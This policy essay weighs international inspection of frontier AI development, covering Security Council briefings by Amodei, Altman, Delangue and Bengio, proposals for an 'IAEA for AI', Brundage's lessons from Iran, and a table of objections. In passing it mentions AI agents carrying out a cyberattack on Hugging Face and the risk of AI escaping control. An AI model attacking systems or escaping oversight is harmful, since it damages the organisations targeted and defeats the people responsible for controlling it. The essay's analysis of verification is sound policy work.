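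In 2024 Britain's AI safety institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. This shows that a developer can give a foreign government some access without losing control of its product. But Britain is a close ally of the United States and the companies agreed to the tests, so this is weak evidence of how they would treat Chinese inspectors.

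Amodei made a more international version of his case to the Security Council on 23 September. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he suggested "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models and, according to Hürriyet Daily News, stronger verification systems. Testing standards would help inspectors, but a country could adopt them and still let only its own institute do the testing.

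Altman told the same meeting that governments accountable to the public should help make the most important decisions about AI. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. AI agents had carried out a cyberattack on his company that year. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI and defended open models as a remedy. A company that publishes a model's weights no longer has to hide them from inspectors, but it may still keep its training data and unreleased models private.

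Bengio, who also spoke, rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race. In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he calls the race "the product of choices" the companies made, and urges governments to set binding international rules instead of letting companies regulate themselves. If he is right about the race, a company could pause alone, and Amodei had just promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required. But a company cannot learn by pausing whether a competitor abroad has paused too.

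### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Researchers have debated inspection more directly, usually by asking whether AI needs an agency like the IAEA. They disagree less than they seem to, because the best-known critics also want some kind of verification.

Belfield would build his International AI Agency gradually. Government institutes would first test frontier models, then coordinate with each other and agree on safeguards at summits. The agency would then monitor compliance, and trial inspections of data centres would come last. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA promotes civil nuclear energy. Building the agency in this order lets governments get used to small amounts of access before anyone asks for more. Its weakness is that the network of institutes he starts from consisted of the United States and its partners, without China, so inspection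 would be practised first among states that already trust each other and the hardest case would be left until later.

Belfield proposes access to advanced chips as the incentive for joining. The supply chain for these chips is concentrated, so restricting them gives more leverage than restricting nuclear equipment, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the offer works only on countries that want the chips and cannot make them. In November 2026 Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own supply. He also thought China was "probably many years behind". If so, the incentive would still have some effect for now. It would have no effect on the United States, because the United States would be the one offering it.

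Wasil focuses on what happens after inspectors report a violation. He notes that the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 while other governments still supported it, so a single major power can badly weaken an agreement even when inspectors are doing their job well. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil also notes that the IAEA's founders had Hiroshima and Nagasaki as proof of the danger, whereas experts still disagree about when and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

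Wasil still sees value in inspection because he thinks trusted inspectors give governments information they could not get otherwise. He expects compliance to vary with politics. He thinks an agreement should allow time for research on controlling advanced AI, perhaps in a joint international laboratory, and need not be permanent. Weak enforcement does less damage if the agreement is temporary, but nobody knows whether the research would take ten years or fifty.

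Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make a formal accusation. States' reluctance to accuse each other has been the obstacle to chemical weapons challenge inspections. Someone would still have to decide in advance what counts as unusual, and governments would then have the same argument about intrusion. The trigger would need to be sensitive enough to prompt inspections without sending inspectors to many data centres that had broken no rules.

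They also say an agency would struggle to hire people who understood what they were inspecting, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, so rules for inspecting it could quickly become outdated, whereas the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

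### What Brundage concludes from Iran

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written while Iran was being bombed, Miles Brundage supports such an agency but thinks Iran shows how little it could achieve alone. By his account, war broke out even though the IAEA had good access and a reputation for neutrality and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran.

Brundage's first explanation is that inspectors can establish facts but cannot make governments want the same thing. Most governments don't want AI to escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons, and he thinks they might agree on minimum standards for such risks and have auditors check them. That would give each side some confidence that its rivals were not abandoning all caution, but it would not settle what to do about a government that wanted to break the rules or a danger the standards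 had left out.

He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and American and Israeli officials apparently disagreed about that. In AI, inspectors might easily keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

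The available time may also be much shorter. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, which left time to negotiate if Iran started working towards one. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. If inspectors visited a data centre once every 30 days, on a day the operator could not predict, a year-long violation would overlap with about 12 visits, but a three-day violation would have only a 10 percent chance of overlapping with any. If the shorter violation left no trace, monitoring would have to be continuous to catch it reliably. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually do some of this monitoring.

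Brundage's reading of Iran is persuasive about the limits of neutral facts, but the IAEA had less access than his argument implies, because Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. He thinks the crisis might not have happened if the nuclear deal had survived.

### Evidence about opinion

There is very little direct evidence on whether officials or the public would accept foreign AI inspectors, or expect a rival to comply. The closest evidence comes from the April 2026 workshop behind the proposals of Andersson Sundén and colleagues. About 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days working with data on past treaties and asking how inspection should work if a treaty existed. Their willingness to design an inspection system shows that specialists consider inspection worth planning for, but the participants had chosen to attend a workshop on arms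 control and AI.

American voters in both parties opposed the unrestricted growth of data centres in the November 2026 elections, according to KJZZ. This does not necessarily mean they would support international inspections. Someone who dislikes a data centre's noise and pollution may have no view on foreign inspectors, or may strongly oppose letting them in.

### Objections that a perfect proof would not remove

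If engineers solved every technical problem and a state could prove that it was complying without revealing any secret, only some of the objections to inspection would disappear.

| Objection or difficulty | Who raised it | Would it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| No international body should control AI | American officials | Yes |
| Regulation would stifle growth | Trump | Yes, because it concerns the limit and not the check |
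| States should have authority over their own data | Algeria | Partly: the data could stay at home, but outsiders would still demand the proof |
| A few countries hold most of the technology | Algeria, Sierra Leone | Yes |
| Countries may not trust each other to comply | Bengio | No, if the proof also covered undeclared sites |
| Powerful states can block or abandon enforcement | Wasil | Yes |
| Inspectors may not see a government's intentions, or may see a violation too late | Brundage | Partly: a faster proof would help with timing but not with intentions |
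| Inspection rules would go out of date quickly | Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Yes, because each new kind of model may need a new rule to prove |

The table does not include the secrecy objection because none of these governments or company leaders publicly refused inspection on the ground that inspectors would learn too much. This is weak evidence that they do not fear it, since nobody has publicly offered them a specific inspection to refuse. Officials in earlier negotiations also often confined such fears to private papers. In 1932, for example, the British Admiralty did not announce that its stocks were dangerously low.

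The stated American objection would largely remain even if a check revealed nothing, because it is to having a global regulator do the checking. A direct exchange between Washington and Beijing might avoid that objection. The two governments could offer each other a count of the chips at a few named data centres, which would expose relatively little and put no international body in charge. If either refused even that, its reasons would be more informative than anything the two have said at the UN.
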